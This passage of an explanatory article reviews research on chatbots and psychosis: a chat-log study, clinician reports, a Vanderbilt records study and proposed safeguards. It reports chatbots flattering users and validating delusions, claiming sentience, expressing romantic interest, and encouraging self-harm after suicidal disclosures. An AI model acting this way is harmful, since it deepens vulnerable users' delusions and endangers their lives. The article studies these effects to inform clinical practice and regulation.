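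Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people, many from a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They defined 28 categories of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used a language model to sort the messages. In a sample of 560, the model's labels matched the researchers' about 78 percent of the time.

The model labeled 15.5 percent of users' messages as showing signs of delusional thinking and more than 70 percent of chatbots' messages as sycophantic. In 37.5 percent of their messages, chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. These results are strong evidence of the agreement King described, although the definition of sycophancy was broad. It included summarizing what users had said to show understanding, which therapists also do.

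Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Users who were already attached may have both written such messages and stayed longer, so this does not prove that romance kept people talking. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 percent of cases.

The 19 logs cannot be used to estimate how common such delusions are, because the researchers looked for people who felt harmed, left out logs without signs of delusion, and had no comparison group or official diagnoses. The logs do suggest that the belief does not always come first. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

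### How often clinicians see such cases

John Torous, whose laboratory built the APA's app evaluation model, expected a wave of patients after news reports of AI psychosis. He said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, an interview from the same month as King's, that the wave never came. His experience is stronger evidence than King's because he specializes in psychosis, while she sees general psychiatry patients. Torous thinks AI very rarely sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it, and more often plays another part in a delusion.

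Other clinicians have seen more cases. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described mostly negative experiences to the New York Times, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Clinicians who had seen a case were probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so these accounts do not show how common such cases are.

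The best estimate so far also comes from Vanderbilt. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients for words related to AI. They read the notes of those with a psychotic disorder and found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. Two of the researchers then sorted these patients by the chatbot's role, using four categories that Torous and his co-authors proposed.

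| Chatbot's role | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | It worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | It becomes the subject of a delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | It sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Co-author | It develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Amplification, the effect King described, was by far the most common. The three catalyst cases most clearly challenge her view, but the researchers relied on a rating system that has not been clinically validated and on clinicians' notes, which may not show whether a patient had symptoms before turning to the chatbot.

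Seventeen of the 28 patients, or 61 percent, were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 percent of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes. But 25 of the 28 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 24 had received outpatient treatment, so the 61 percent figure doesn't show that chatbots usually cause psychosis in healthy people. Only ten of the 28 were outside the amplifier group, so at least seven of the first-episode patients were in it. In those patients, the chatbot probably worsened an illness that was already beginning.

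The Vanderbilt figures also help explain why King had not seen a clear case. They amount to about one in 7,700 patients, so a psychiatrist with 500 patients would probably see none. The true rate is likely higher, because the search could find chatbot use only if a clinician had asked about it and written it down. A Danish study found a higher rate. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the study covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, and Moore and colleagues report that it found 38 cases of possible harm from chatbots, or about one in 1,400. Those cases cover harm to mental health in general, and even at that rate most psychiatrists with 500 patients would not have one. King's experience is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are safe.

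The first-episode finding supports King's advice to ask every patient about AI, because a clinician who asks only people with a known psychotic illness would miss many of those in the Vanderbilt group. Bergson and colleagues also recommend asking routinely.

Much of this evidence concerns GPT-4o, an unusually sycophantic model that OpenAI retired in early 2026. It accounted for 81 percent of the conversations in the chat-log study, and Vanderbilt clinicians documented 24 of their 28 cases after its release in May 2024. More people were using chatbots by then, so the timing does not prove that GPT-4o was the cause. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which a newer model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. But Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy in GPT-5, and *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes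 a test in which ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to prompts that suggested psychosis.

### King's call for evidence and regulation

King told HCPLive that AI would ideally "help augment care", but that researchers need good evidence on whether it can be used safely in new ways. She thought it might also disrupt traditional care, especially as companies sell more mental health tools directly to the public. She called for stronger regulation but, as in 2023, did not propose a specific rule in the published remarks.

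Others have proposed more specific safeguards. In the March feature, Dominic Sisti, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, called for age restrictions, HIPAA-compliant privacy standards, and ways to redirect users who are in danger. Moore and colleagues would bar general-purpose chatbots from claiming to be sentient or expressing romantic or platonic interest in users. Small might have benefited less from that rule than from a chatbot that acknowledged Aven did not exist.

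Some of the evidence King wants may come from combining chat logs with medical records. Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses for the people whose conversations they studied, and Bergson and colleagues had diagnoses but not the conversations. Sarma's group is inviting psychiatric patients in San Francisco to share their chat logs and will compare them with what it knows about the patients' mental health. If the logs go back far enough, they could help show whether a patient's delusion began before the chatbot agreed with it.
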